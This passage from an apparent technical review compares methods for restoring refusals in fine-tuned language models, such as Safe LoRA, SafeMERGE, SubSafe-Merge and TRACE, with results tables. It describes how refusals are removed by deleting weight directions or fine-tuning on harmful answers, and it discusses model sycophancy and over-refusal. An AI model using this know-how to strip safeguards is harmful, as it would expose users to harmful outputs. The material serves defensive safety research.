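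| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Attack success | School mathematics (GSM8K) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 80 | 74 |
| One direction per layer deleted | 64 | 79 | 73 |

They also measured what share of each of several task vectors lay in the subspace. The share was about 0.1% for each of five skills (mathematics, programming, medicine, finance and law), roughly what chance would give. It was 99% for a model whose refusals the same makers had removed in the same way.

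This is good evidence that a very small change can disable many refusals without hurting a model's knowledge or arithmetic. It is weaker evidence that safety itself is one-dimensional, because the subspace comes from an edit that was already simple. In the five models that Ma and colleagues profiled, the largest part of the difference was 69 to 96 times the size of the second largest. That ratio reflects the method used to remove refusals, and a different method could give a different subspace.

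Disabling refusals is also easier than restoring them, because a repaired model must again tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Neither GSM8K nor MMLU tests that ability.

### The directions of the whole alignment update

Ponkshe and colleagues studied a much broader delta, the alignment delta, which is the aligned model's weights minus those of the pre-trained model it came from. Their five models were Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen2.5 at 1.5B, 3B and 7B. They fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful answers. They then kept only the part of each resulting weight update that lay in the top directions of the alignment delta, and added it back to the aligned model.

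The top directions held no more of the harmful update than of the mathematics update. For both updates, the energy in the top directions grew in proportion to the number of directions, as it did for random directions. But the part in the top directions changed the model's behaviour more than an equally large part in random ones. The table shows this for a quarter of the directions. Accuracy is the percentage of GSM8K problems solved after mathematics training. Harmfulness is GPT-4o-mini's average score, from 1 to 5, for answers to AdvBench prompts after harmful training.

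| Model | Accuracy: aligned | top quarter | random quarter | whole update | Harmfulness: aligned | top quarter | random quarter | whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13 | 21 | 17 | 36 | 2.80 | 3.29 | 3.05 | 4.07 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47 | 53 | 50 | 61 | 1.55 | 1.80 | 1.65 | 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61 | 64 | 63 | 72 | 1.47 | 1.71 | 1.50 | 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74 | 74 | 75 | 81 | 1.30 | 1.56 | 1.40 | 2.12 |
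| Llama 2 7B | 20 | 24 | 23 | 30 | 1.74 | 2.34 | 1.91 | 3.41 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strengthen useful and harmful learning alike, so they reflect how sensitive the model is in general, not its safety in particular. The results for the two smallest models fit this conclusion well. In the other three, the top directions raised harmfulness noticeably more than random ones did, but accuracy differed by no more than a point. That could mean the top directions have some special connection to safety, or it could mean mathematics training improved these models less, which would make any extra gain hard to see.

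Customers' datasets are more likely to be mixed than purely harmful, so Ponkshe and colleagues made a dataset of 20% harmful answers and 80% mathematics. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on it raised mathematics accuracy from 20% to 30% and the harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.08. This time they removed the top directions from the update and kept the rest, hoping to lose the harmful part and keep the mathematics, but harmfulness and accuracy fell together. Removing the top directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, and harmfulness fell at about the same rate either way.

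Neither general damage nor over-refusal explains the result in the smaller Qwen models. Their MMLU scores stayed within about a point across all settings, and they refused only 3% to 6% of harmless requests. Restricting the projection to single layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't help either. The pattern was the same in a Llama model made safer with a different training method.

### Comparing the updates with each other

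The top directions of the alignment delta could simply be the wrong place to look. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore also compared the updates with each other, using a measure they call mode subspace overlap. For two deltas $V$ and $W$, take as many top output directions of each as it takes to cover a chosen fraction $\eta$ of its energy. Put them in the columns of $Q_V$ and $Q_W$, which have $k_V$ and $k_W$ columns. Then

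$$\text{MSO}(V, W; \eta) = \frac{\lVert Q_V^\top Q_W\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)}$$

The entries of $Q_V^\top Q_W$ are the cosines between the two sets of directions. The measure is 0 if every direction in one set is perpendicular to every direction in the other, and 1 if one subspace contains the other. For random subspaces in $d$ dimensions, the expected value is $\max(k_V, k_W)/d$.

The floor and one wall of a room lie in two planes in three dimensions. The planes share the line where they meet and are otherwise perpendicular, so their overlap is 1/2. Two random planes have an expected overlap of 2/3, so 1/2 is lower than chance. For two small subspaces in a space with thousands of dimensions, an overlap of 1/2 would be very high.

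If there were a safety subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should share it, since the harmful update breaks the safety that the alignment update builds. All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the alignment and harmful updates were never the pair that overlapped most. In the main comparison, that pair was the mathematics and harmful updates.

This result is weaker evidence against a safety direction than it looks. The mathematics and harmful updates start from the same aligned model and come from short training runs on questions and answers, which could make them similar for reasons unrelated to safety. The measure also gives every direction equal weight, so it can rule out a large shared region but would miss a single important direction. For example, if two updates each span 200 directions and share only the one that controls refusals, their overlap is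 1/200, or 0.005, which is below the 0.05 or so expected by chance in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

Ponkshe and colleagues found the same kind of overlap in activations. They ran 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through the models and compared the main directions of the activations. The directions for the two harmful sets were not consistently closer to each other than to those for the mathematics set. The same objection applies, since a refusal signal could be a small part of what the network computes about a prompt.

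### Refusal is narrower than safety

The two studies reach opposite conclusions largely because they start from different deltas. Ma and colleagues used a delta made to change only refusals. The other study used the alignment update, which also teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems. That update raised the GSM8K accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 21% to 47%, so it's unsurprising that its top directions help with mathematics.

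Ponkshe and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by making a narrower delta. They fine-tuned two pre-trained Llama models only on safe answers and saw the same entanglement. But this training did not make the models very safe, so the delta may have contained little that was related to safety. The models' harmfulness scores fell from 4.13 to 3.41 and from 4.27 to 3.54 out of 5, compared with 2.80 and 1.74 for Meta's own aligned versions.

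They also accept that one can find a direction that controls refusals in a particular model, but they dispute that such a direction affects only safety and stays the same through further training. *Safety Direction Adapter* provides evidence on the second point by comparing the refusal direction of an aligned model with those of public models fine-tuned from it. For versions of Llama-3.2-1B, the cosine similarity ranged from 0.18 to 1.00, so the direction was unchanged in some fine-tuned models and very different in others. For Qwen3-1.7B, the range was 0.71 to 0.98.

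### Safety can fail along other directions

If all refusals depended on the subspace that Ma and colleagues found, a delta outside it would not weaken them. They tested this with six public copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whose makers had tried to stop them from refusing. Most makers edited the weights directly, but one used ordinary further training. The table gives each copy's overlap with the subspace and the percentage of harmful requests it complied with.

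| Copy | Overlap | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Original aligned model | – | 20 |
| Same maker and method as the reference copy | 0.99 | 61 |
| Second maker, version 1 | 0.003 | 21 |
| Second maker, version 2 | 0.32 | 68 |
| Third maker, version 1.0 | 0.29 | 67 |
| Third maker, version 1.1 | 0.002 | 42 |
| Fourth maker, further training | 0.001 | 63 |

The last copy is the clearest counterexample. Its task vector overlaps the subspace about as little as one for medicine or law, yet the copy is about as unsafe as the one with an overlap of 0.99. When Ma and colleagues added this task vector to the aligned model with a coefficient of 0.6, the attack success rate rose from 20% to 47%. When they removed the small part that lay in the subspace, using their projection method, SubSafe-Merge, the rate fell only to 45%.

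The second maker's first version changed the weights almost as much as the reference edit did, yet its overlap was still near zero. The small overlap therefore can't be explained by a measurement too coarse for small edits. That version also kept its refusals, so we can't tell from the overlap whether a large change outside the subspace is dangerous.

One plausible explanation is that refusing takes several steps. The network has to recognise that a request is harmful, connect this to a decision to refuse, and then write the refusal. Damage to any of these steps could prevent the refusal, and the steps probably depend on different weights. Guo and colleagues found signs that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the middle step and leaves recognition intact. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, a LoRA trained on Alpaca had an overlap of only 0.034 but raised the attack success rate from 20% to 28%.

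A safety vector made from one unsafe copy may therefore miss the damage in a customer's model, as RESTA's results suggested. However, a repair doesn't have to reverse the damage exactly. If a direction still controls refusals in the damaged model, strengthening it might compensate for a fault elsewhere.

### Safety Direction Adapter: a patch with one direction

*Safety Direction Adapter* does this without any training. It runs harmful and harmless prompts through an aligned model and records the activations at the last token before the answer. The mean for the harmless prompts, subtracted from the mean for the harmful ones, gives a direction, which the method scales to a length of 1 and calls $v$. For a weight matrix $W$ of the aligned model, the patch is

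$$\Delta W = \lambda\,v\,(v^\top W)$$

For an input $x$, $v^\top Wx$ measures how strongly the layer's output points along $v$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the patch would raise a value of 3 in the aligned model to 3.6 and leave a value of 0 unchanged. Because the patch amplifies the existing value, it can in principle change the output for harmful requests and leave the output unchanged for others.

The patch is computed once from the aligned model and added to models fine-tuned from it. In a fine-tuned model, it therefore adds a fifth of the signal that the aligned model's matrix would have produced from the same input. The patch has rank 1, so an operator can store it as a very small LoRA and either merge it into the model or keep it separate. Finding the direction took one or two minutes on a single GPU for models with 1 to 2 billion weights.

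The version of the method with the fullest results uses a different $v$ in each layer, with $\lambda$ set to 0.2 for small models and 0.4 for larger ones. The table gives its average scores on public fine-tuned models from four families. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. "Cyber" measures safe responses to requests for help with cyberattacks, and "harmless accepted" is the share of harmless requests that the model answers.

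| Family (number of fine-tuned models) | Safety: no patch | patch | Cyber: no patch | patch | Harmless accepted: no patch | patch | Knowledge and reasoning: no patch | patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (8) | 50.9 | 59.3 | 56.1 | 59.1 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (4) | 64.7 | 68.2 | 60.1 | 69.0 | 26.3 | 24.4 | 22.0 | 22.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (4) | 66.0 | 67.2 | 66.6 | 70.5 | 31.3 | 26.9 | 23.1 | 24.7 |
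| Qwen3.5-27B (4) | 52.7 | 58.3 | 66.6 | 69.6 | 41.1 | 33.5 | 43.0 | 40.5 |

The patch improved safety but worsened over-refusal in all four model families. In the largest model, it raised safety by 5.6 points and lowered acceptance by 7.6 points. Its effect also varied between models in ways the averages don't show. It lowered the mean of the four scores for three of the eight Llama-3.2-1B models.

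The problem is clearer in a stronger version, which applies one shared direction to every layer with $\lambda = 1$. On the Qwen3-1.7B models, it raised the cyber score by 26.8 points. But acceptance of harmless requests fell from 26.3% to 4.6%, and the score for knowledge and reasoning fell from 22.0 to 9.2, so the direction represents more than harmfulness.

What the "safety direction" represents depends partly on the harmless prompts used to find it. The standard version draws them from tests of over-refusal and general knowledge, so subtracting their mean pushes the direction away from the kinds of request that a model should answer. The experimenters replaced these prompts with ordinary Alpaca instructions for two models on which the patch had done badly. The original patch had lowered the Llama model's acceptance by 4.8 points, while the new one raised it by 1.2. For the Qwen model,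 a 4.2-point loss in acceptance became a 4.5-point gain, but the gain in safety shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6. Because the two models were chosen for their poor results, they can't show how well the replacement would work in general.

The comparison with RESTA offers some support for the idea that safety depends on only a few directions in the weights. On the eight Llama-3.2-1B models, the rank-1 patch and RESTA both raised the mean of the four scores from 36.1 to 38.4, even though RESTA changes the weights in many directions. The rank-1 patch improved safety more (8.5 points against 5.9), but it lowered acceptance of harmless requests by 2.1 points, while RESTA raised it by 1.6.

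These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scoring. Three language models judged each answer, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of items. The final label was usually a majority vote, and relying on a single judge could turn a measured safety gain into a loss. The prompts used to find the direction came from the same benchmarks as the test prompts, though the two sets did not overlap. All the safety tests were static. The paper warns that someone could misuse the same kind of patch to weaken refusals, and it recommends controlling access to the directions.

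### Sycophancy in a single layer

Besides refusal, researchers have also traced sycophancy to a few directions. Sycophancy is the tendency to defer to a user's opinion even when it is wrong. Noël's *Belief Without Justification* describes the typical case as a model that states a fact correctly when asked neutrally, then disavows it once the user expresses the opposite belief.

*Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, a companion paper by Noël presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion weights. In ten of them, sycophancy depended on the top directions of one weight matrix in one layer. Shrinking the strongest direction of that matrix steadily reduced how often the model sided with the user in a forced choice, while strengthening it produced sycophancy on neutral inputs. Because strengthening the direction had the opposite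 effect, shrinking it is unlikely to have reduced sycophancy merely by damaging the model.

The edit requires no training and no examples of sycophancy. For each layer, Noël calculates a signal-to-noise ratio from the weights alone, and uses it both to choose the layer and to limit the strength of the edit, $\alpha$:

$$|\alpha| \ll \frac{1}{\text{SNR}}$$

If a layer's ratio were 20, for example, $\alpha$ would have to be well below 0.05. The pattern of ratios across layers also sorts models by whether they store sycophancy in one place, concentrate it weakly or spread it out. This classification is meant to predict whether editing one layer will work. Such a prediction would be useful for patches in general, because a developer could rule out an edit that won't work before testing it.

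On one model, Gemma-4-E2B-it, the edit both reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning. Stronger edits to the chosen layer affected other abilities, but not in proportion to their strength. This fits Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that the top directions of a delta affect both useful and harmful behaviour, although they studied updates and Noël edits the weight matrix itself. A forced-choice test also measures only whether the model agrees with the user. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise, so a model that no longer endorses false claims may still flatter the user.

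## Projecting a delta away from unsafe directions

RESTA and EnchTable leave the customer's delta unchanged and add a second one to counteract the damage. Projection methods instead edit the customer's delta, either keeping only the part that lies in directions the developer considers safe or removing the part in directions the developer considers unsafe. Researchers disagree about whether weights have separate safety directions at all, but every projection method requires the developer to choose some.

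### A projection with two weights

Suppose fine-tuning changed a model with two weights by the delta $d = (2, 1)$, and the chosen direction is $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. Multiplying matching entries and adding them gives $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$, so the delta extends 2 units along $u$. It therefore splits into two parts:

$$(2, 1) = (1.2, 1.6) + (0.8, -0.6)$$

The first part, $(1.2, 1.6)$, is $2u$, and the second, $(0.8, -0.6)$, is at right angles to $u$. The developer keeps only the first part if $u$ is a safe direction, and only the second if $u$ is unsafe.

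For a whole weight matrix, put the chosen output directions in the columns of $U$ and let $P = UU^\top$, as in the measure of overlap. The two operations are then

$$\Delta_{\text{keep}} = P\Delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_{\text{remove}} = (I - P)\Delta = \Delta - P\Delta$$

Removing a few chosen directions from a delta can discard far less of it than keeping only those directions. With eight directions out of 4,096, removing them discards about 0.2% of the energy of an unrelated delta on average, while keeping only those eight discards the other 99.8%.

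### Safe LoRA

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses a four-step method that edits a LoRA in the layers where its weight change only weakly resembles the change made by alignment training. In those layers, it keeps the part that resembles alignment training and removes the rest.

1. For each layer, compute an alignment matrix $V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$. The two models are normally a published chat model and its base model, so this takes no data and no training.
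2. Build a matrix $C$ from $V$ that plays the role of $P$.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the layer's LoRA update $\Delta W$ and $C\Delta W$.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold $\tau$, replace $\Delta W$ with $C\Delta W$. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

Since $\Delta W = BA$, the replacement equals $(CB)A$. Only $B$ changes, and the adapter keeps its rank.

If the projection is exact, the similarity in step 3 is the square root of the share of energy inside the chosen directions. In the two-weight example, that share is 80%, so the similarity is 0.89. A threshold of 0.35 would select layers with less than about 12% of their energy in the alignment directions.

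Safe LoRA doesn't normally use an exact projection, however. The exact formula is $V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$, which took Hsu and colleagues about 2.2 seconds to compute, compared with less than a hundredth of a second for their default:

$$C = \frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V\rVert_F}$$

If $V$ is square and invertible, the exact formula gives the identity matrix and leaves the update unchanged. The default matrix, $C$, weights directions instead of selecting them. If $V$ has size $\sigma_i$ in its $i$-th output direction, $C$ multiplies the part of the update in that direction by $\sigma_i^2/\lVert V\rVert_F$, where a true projection would multiply it by 1 or 0. These multipliers add up to $\lVert V\rVert_F$. If that total were 4 and $V$ were spread evenly over 4,096 directions, each multiplier would be about 0.001, and the update would almost vanish.

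The published results fit this reading. *Safe LoRA* trained rank-8 adapters on two attention matrices per layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat. In the first and last rows, utility is GPT-4's rating out of 10. In the other two, it is the percentage word overlap with reference summaries. Attack success is the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered without a stock refusal phrase.

| Training data | Utility: LoRA | Safe LoRA | Attack success: LoRA | Safe LoRA |
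|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 4.54 | 6.34 | 95.8 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries + 100 harmful examples | 50.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 | 8.8 |
| Dialogue summaries only | 49.6 | 51.0 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Alpaca | 5.06 | 5.62 | 86.7 | 6.7 |

Before fine-tuning, the model had a rating of 6.31 and an attack success rate of 3.0%. Projecting every layer, as in the first row, returned both figures almost exactly to these values, as deleting the adapter would have done.

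The second row is a better test because the model had learned something useful in training. It scored only 34% on summaries beforehand, and Safe LoRA preserved nearly all of the improvement. In this test the threshold was 0.35, and only about 11% of the adapted matrices fell below it. A much simpler defence, mixing ten safety examples into the training data, worked nearly as well, with a score of 50.2% and an attack success rate of 10.3%. But it failed on the much larger Alpaca dataset, where the attack success rate stayed at 80%.

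Results depend heavily on the threshold. Raising it from 0.35 to 0.45 increased the share of projected matrices from 11% to 39%, and the share rose to 72% at 0.55. Projecting more matrices tended to lower the summarisation score.

A low similarity also doesn't show that a layer has become unsafe. It shows that the layer's update is unlike the change from base model to chat model, which involved much more than learning to refuse. An update that adds a new skill could easily have a low similarity too.

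### SafeMERGE: blending in a safe adapter

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, use the same similarity test but don't project the layers that fail it. They train a second LoRA on harmful requests with safe answers, and blend it with the customer's LoRA in those layers only:

$$\Delta W_{\text{new}} = \alpha\,\Delta W_{\text{customer}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.7$, a failing layer keeps 70% of the customer's update. The matrix $C$ is now used only to choose the layers. SafeMERGE is a hybrid because it shrinks the customer's delta and adds a second one. The provider needs 100 to 2,500 publicly available safety examples and can reuse the safe LoRA for every customer with the same backbone.

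The table shows results for four models fine-tuned on school mathematics (GSM8K). Harmfulness is the percentage of answers to harmful requests from the DirectHarm set that a safety classifier labelled unsafe.

| Model | Maths: before | fine-tuned | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE | Harmfulness: before | fine-tuned | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 22.7 | 27.4 | 26.2 | 27.0 | 5.0 | 27.8 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
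| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.8 | 78.2 | 77.9 | 78.5 | 11.3 | 28.3 | 15.1 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 58.4 | 70.1 | 74.4 | 72.9 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 22.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.6 | 77.0 | 78.1 | 78.4 | 14.2 | 22.1 | 19.4 | 10.1 |

SafeMERGE kept the mathematics and changed only 28 to 34 LoRA layers per model. Three of the four models ended up safer than before fine-tuning. Projection alone would not explain this, but the models had also received extra safety training through the safe LoRA. This may also have made them refuse more harmless requests, which none of the utility tests measured. One of those tests, MMLU, could hardly have shown damage to Llama-2, which scored 23.6% before fine-tuning, about the same as guessing.

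The results depend heavily on which layers are chosen. When Djuhera and colleagues selected layers by how far the weights had moved rather than by cosine similarity, Llama-3.1's mathematics score fell to 42.1% and its harmfulness was still 17.4%. The best similarity thresholds were between about 0.6 and 0.8, roughly twice the threshold that worked for summaries in Safe LoRA.

### CSULoRA: shrinking instead of deleting

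A threshold treats each layer as either fine or faulty. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, adjust every adapted layer by a calculated amount. They also look at both sides of the alignment matrix, taking the main output directions and the main input directions, with enough of each to cover 95% of the matrix's energy. If $P_L$ and $P_R$ project onto these two sets, a LoRA update splits into four blocks:

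- $P_L\Delta W P_R$, which fits the alignment matrix on both sides;
- $P_L\Delta W(I - P_R)$, which fits only on the output side;
- $(I - P_L)\Delta W P_R$, which fits only on the input side;
- $(I - P_L)\Delta W(I - P_R)$, which fits on neither.

CSULoRA leaves the first block unchanged and multiplies each of the others by

$$\gamma_b = \frac{1}{1 + E_b/E_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad E_{\text{ref}} = E_{\text{both}} + 0.05\,E_{\text{total}}$$

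where $E_b$ is the block's energy and $E_{\text{both}}$ is the energy of the first block. This is the exact solution to a problem that balances two aims, staying close to the original update and having little energy outside the alignment directions. Finally, the method finds the closest matrix with the adapter's original rank, so that the result is still an ordinary LoRA.

Suppose the four blocks have energies of 10, 20, 20 and 50. Then $E_{\text{ref}}$ is 15, the two middle blocks shrink to 43% of their size, and the last shrinks to 23%. If the last block contained all the energy, it would shrink even more strongly, to less than 5%.

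The test used 19,000 examples of instructions with several constraints, such as length and format, mixed with 1,000 harmful examples. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues chose this task because, in preliminary trials on summaries and general instructions, utility scores barely changed after fine-tuning, so they couldn't have used those scores to tell whether a correction removed what the model had learned. In the table, utility is average accuracy in following constraints, and both measures are percentages.

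| Version | Llama-3.2-3B: utility | attack success | Gemma-3-4B: utility | attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 73.6 | 2.7 | 76.5 | 2.5 |
| LoRA | 83.0 | 60.6 | 84.4 | 48.9 |
| Safe LoRA | 80.9 | 62.1 | 85.1 | 4.0 |
| RESTA | 66.5 | 5.2 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| CSULoRA | 79.2 | 1.7 | 85.8 | 1.4 |

CSULoRA restored refusals in both Gemma and Llama. It kept all of the improvement in Gemma but only about 60% of it in Llama. Safe LoRA, at the same threshold of 0.5, worked well on Gemma but not at all on Llama. At a threshold of 0.35, it selected so few matrices that it made almost no difference.

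These results come from two small models and one training mixture. The attack success rates also depend on a search for refusal phrases, which doesn't check whether an answer is harmful. CSULoRA has no threshold to tune, but it still relies on two chosen values, the 95% and the 0.05.

### SubSafe-Merge: removing the refusal-removal directions

SubSafe-Merge, by Ma and colleagues, removes a small set of unsafe directions instead of keeping a set of safe ones. Before adding a task vector $\tau$ to the aligned model, the method deletes the part of $\tau$ that lies in the subspace they had built from a refusal-removed copy:

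$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + \lambda\,(I - P_S)\,\tau$$

where $P_S$ projects onto the top eight directions in each layer. With several task vectors, it treats each one in the same way.

The experiments merged task vectors from various donor models, using a coefficient of 0.6. The table gives attack success rates in percent on 400 harmful requests, along with each donor's overlap with the subspace.

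| Backbone and donor | Overlap | Aligned model | Plain merge | SubSafe-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, refusals removed in the same way | 0.99 | 20 | 46 | 18 |
| Llama, refusals removed in the same way | 0.99 | 17 | 31 | 18 |
| Mistral, refusals removed in the same way | 0.99 | 48 | 59 | 48 |
| Qwen, refusals removed by another maker | 0.32 | 20 | 62 | 42 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on Alpaca | 0.03 | 20 | 28 | 29 |
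| Qwen, decensored by further training | 0.001 | 20 | 47 | 45 |

The repair is complete when the overlap is 0.99, partial at 0.32 and negligible below that. So the method works well against the kind of edit it was built from but barely helps against ordinary fine-tuning, which is what most customers do.

Mathematics scores barely changed in the first three rows. Qwen stayed at 80%, Llama went from 69% to 71% and Mistral stayed at 49%. This is weak evidence that the projection preserves skills, because these donors had no new skill to lose and the projection deleted about 99% of the energy of their task vectors, which left nearly the aligned model. There is better evidence in the task vectors of the five skills Ma and colleagues measured. They barely overlap with the subspace, so removing it should hardly affect them. A harder test would use one donor that had both gained a skill and lost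 its refusals.

SubSafe-Merge has an advantage over adding less of the donor. A plain merge on Qwen still had an attack success rate of about 26% with the coefficient reduced to 0.2. But dropping whole layer updates that overlapped with the subspace worked as well as projection. Ma and colleagues dropped 57 of 339 updates and got an attack success rate of 17%, with a mathematics score of 81%. They call this baseline SafeMERGE, but it has no safe LoRA to blend in.

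### Safe Delta and the cost on mixed data

Lu and colleagues proposed Safe Delta in 2025. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues describe it as estimating how much the customer's delta has reduced safety and correcting the delta accordingly. According to Li and colleagues, it suppresses the safety-sensitive parts of the delta only when the delta departs far enough from safe behaviour. It also adds a safety patch, altered to interfere less with the customer's task.

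In the TRACE comparison, Li and colleagues also applied Safe Delta and Safe LoRA to the models fine-tuned on an ordinary task mixed with 500 harmful examples. All figures are percentages.

| Model and task | Task score: no patch | Safe LoRA | Safe Delta | Safety rate: no patch | Safe LoRA | Safe Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, dialogue summaries | 47 | 8 | 37 | 11 | 83 | 98 |
| Llama, database queries | 76 | 49 | 69 | 20 | 93 | 98 |
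| Llama, mathematics | 40 | 33 | 2 | 12 | 92 | 98 |
| Qwen, dialogue summaries | 50 | 50 | 44 | 2 | 86 | 100 |
| Qwen, database queries | 77 | 90 | 61 | 4 | 68 | 100 |
| Qwen, mathematics | 59 | 67 | 78 | 1 | 99 | 100 |

Safe Delta made every model safe, but it cut Llama's mathematics score from 40% to 2%. Safe LoRA cut Llama's summarisation score from 47% to 8%, but it did not measurably reduce Qwen's performance on any of the three tasks.

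Oddly, Safe Delta did much worse on purely harmful data, with the same 500 harmful examples leaving Llama with a safety rate of only 12% when there was no task data. Li and colleagues suggest that mixed training changes the weights more, so Safe Delta suppresses more of the delta, including the part that holds the task. If so, the amount it suppresses depends partly on how much a customer has trained, and an honest customer with a lot of data could lose task performance.

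Safe LoRA and Safe Delta also worsened the task performance of some models trained only on harmless data. Safe LoRA lowered Llama's scores from 51% to 40% on summaries, from 81% to 53% on database queries and from 55% to 39% on mathematics. Safe Delta lowered Qwen's mathematics score from 42% to 20% but raised Llama's from 55% to 71%. The untouched Llama model scored 73.8% in the tests by Djuhera and colleagues, so fine-tuning had probably damaged its mathematical ability and Safe Delta undid some of the damage, perhaps simply by moving the model back towards its starting point.

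The summarisation loss was also smaller in Safe LoRA's original test, where the score fell by less than a point at the same threshold of 0.35. That test used an older Llama model, adapters on two matrices per layer and 100 harmful examples. The later test changed all the weights, used 500 harmful examples and took its safety reference from a deliberately unsafe copy. Any of these differences could matter, and nobody has tested them one at a time.

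### When projection removes what the customer learned

Projection can't distinguish a useful change from a harmful one in the same direction. If a delta is the sum of a task part and a harmful part, then

$$(I - P)(\Delta_{\text{task}} + \Delta_{\text{harm}}) = (I - P)\Delta_{\text{task}} + (I - P)\Delta_{\text{harm}}$$

so both parts lose whatever lies in the chosen directions. Return to the two-weight model and treat $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ as unsafe. A task that needs the change $(0.8, -0.6)$ loses nothing, because that change is at right angles to $u$. A task that needs $(1, 0)$ keeps $(0.64, -0.48)$ and loses 36% of its energy. A task that needs a change along $u$ itself loses everything.

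Task learning should therefore survive when the removed directions are few and the task hardly uses them, as with SubSafe-Merge and the five skills. Task learning should suffer when the removed directions are broad, or when a method keeps only the parts of an update that resemble earlier alignment training, since a new skill need not resemble that training. If harmful behaviour and mathematics share directions, that would also explain why Ponkshe and colleagues could not remove the harmful part of a mixed update without losing mathematical ability.

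However, they can't fully explain the worst losses. Deleting a customer's whole delta would return the aligned model, and the aligned Llama scores about 74% on mathematics, far above the corrected model's 2%. The two older Llama models in *Safe LoRA* scored 34% and 29% on summaries before any training, well above the 8% measured after correction. The corrected models must have been damaged in some other way, or have given answers in a format the scoring program couldn't read.

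Correcting layers separately can damage a model. For example, a network with output $w_2w_1x$ and both weights equal to 1 still outputs $x$ if fine-tuning changes $w_1$ to 2 and $w_2$ to 0.5. If a projection then undoes the change to $w_1$ but leaves $w_2$ alone, the output becomes $0.5x$, which neither the original nor the fine-tuned network would give. In a large model, later layers have similarly adapted to changes in earlier ones, so a method that corrects only some layers can leave others adapted to changes that have been removed.

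A provider can check whether the projection reduced performance by comparing the corrected model's score with those of the aligned model and the customer's model. A score between the two suggests that the projection removed some of what the customer's model had learned, while a score below both means that it damaged the model in some other way.

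## Patches trained to be merged

A provider that uses RESTA has to make the safety vector before it can find out whether the vector restores refusals in a customer's model and what else it changes. Several methods from 2026 instead train the patch for its intended use. They differ in how much they adjust the patch for each customer. TRACE adds the same patch to every model, SafeGene tunes one number per layer, and neural weight translation and one-example repair produce a new correction for each customer.

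### TRACE: training a patch on a deteriorating model

Li and colleagues train one LoRA patch for each backbone. The provider can't see future customers' data, so TRACE trains the patch while simulating a customer who damages the model. Training starts from the aligned backbone $\theta_0$ and a LoRA $\phi_0$ that has no effect yet.

1. Switch the patch off and take one training step on the backbone, using harmful questions with harmful answers ($B_{\text{harm}}$) and ordinary instructions ($B_{\text{task}}$):

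$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_\theta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_{t-1};\, B_{\text{harm}}, B_{\text{task}})$$

2. Freeze the backbone, switch the patch on and take one training step on the patch, using harmful questions with refusals ($B_{\text{refuse}}$) and the ordinary instructions:

$$\phi_t = \phi_{t-1} - \eta_\phi\,\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}(\theta_t + \phi_{t-1};\, B_{\text{refuse}}, B_{\text{task}})$$

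3. Repeat both steps with new batches, for ten passes over the data.
4. Discard the damaged backbone, keep the final patch $\phi$, and deploy $\theta_{\text{customer}} + \phi$ for every customer.

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on the desired answers, and $\eta_\theta$ and $\eta_\phi$ are learning rates. The LoRA has rank 64 and covers every linear layer in the transformer blocks. Li and colleagues used 5,000 harmful and 5,000 ordinary examples, and paired every harmful question with the same one-sentence refusal. Training the patch for Llama took about 21 minutes, and merging it into a customer's model took 0.4 seconds.

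In RESTA's terms, the simulated backbone starts with no damage and loses more safety at each step, so the patch has to work for many values of $c$ instead of one. Training on the ordinary instructions in step 2 also penalises side effects, which RESTA's subtraction does not do. If the patch starts to spoil harmless answers, the training error rises and the next update corrects the patch.

Training never returns to an earlier, less damaged backbone, so a late update could undo what the patch learned at the start. This doesn't seem to have done much harm, since the undamaged Llama model's MMLU score fell only from 68.3% to 68.0% when Li and colleagues added the finished patch.

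They also removed parts of the procedure one at a time. This table shows the safety rate of a fine-tuned customer model and the MMLU score of the original backbone, both in percent.

| Training of the patch | Safety rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 9.6 | 68.3 |
| On the aligned backbone only | 16.0 | 65.9 |
| On the final damaged backbone only | 9.0 | 66.4 |
| No ordinary data in step 1 | 2.9 | 24.7 |
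| No ordinary data in step 2 | 5.1 | 24.7 |
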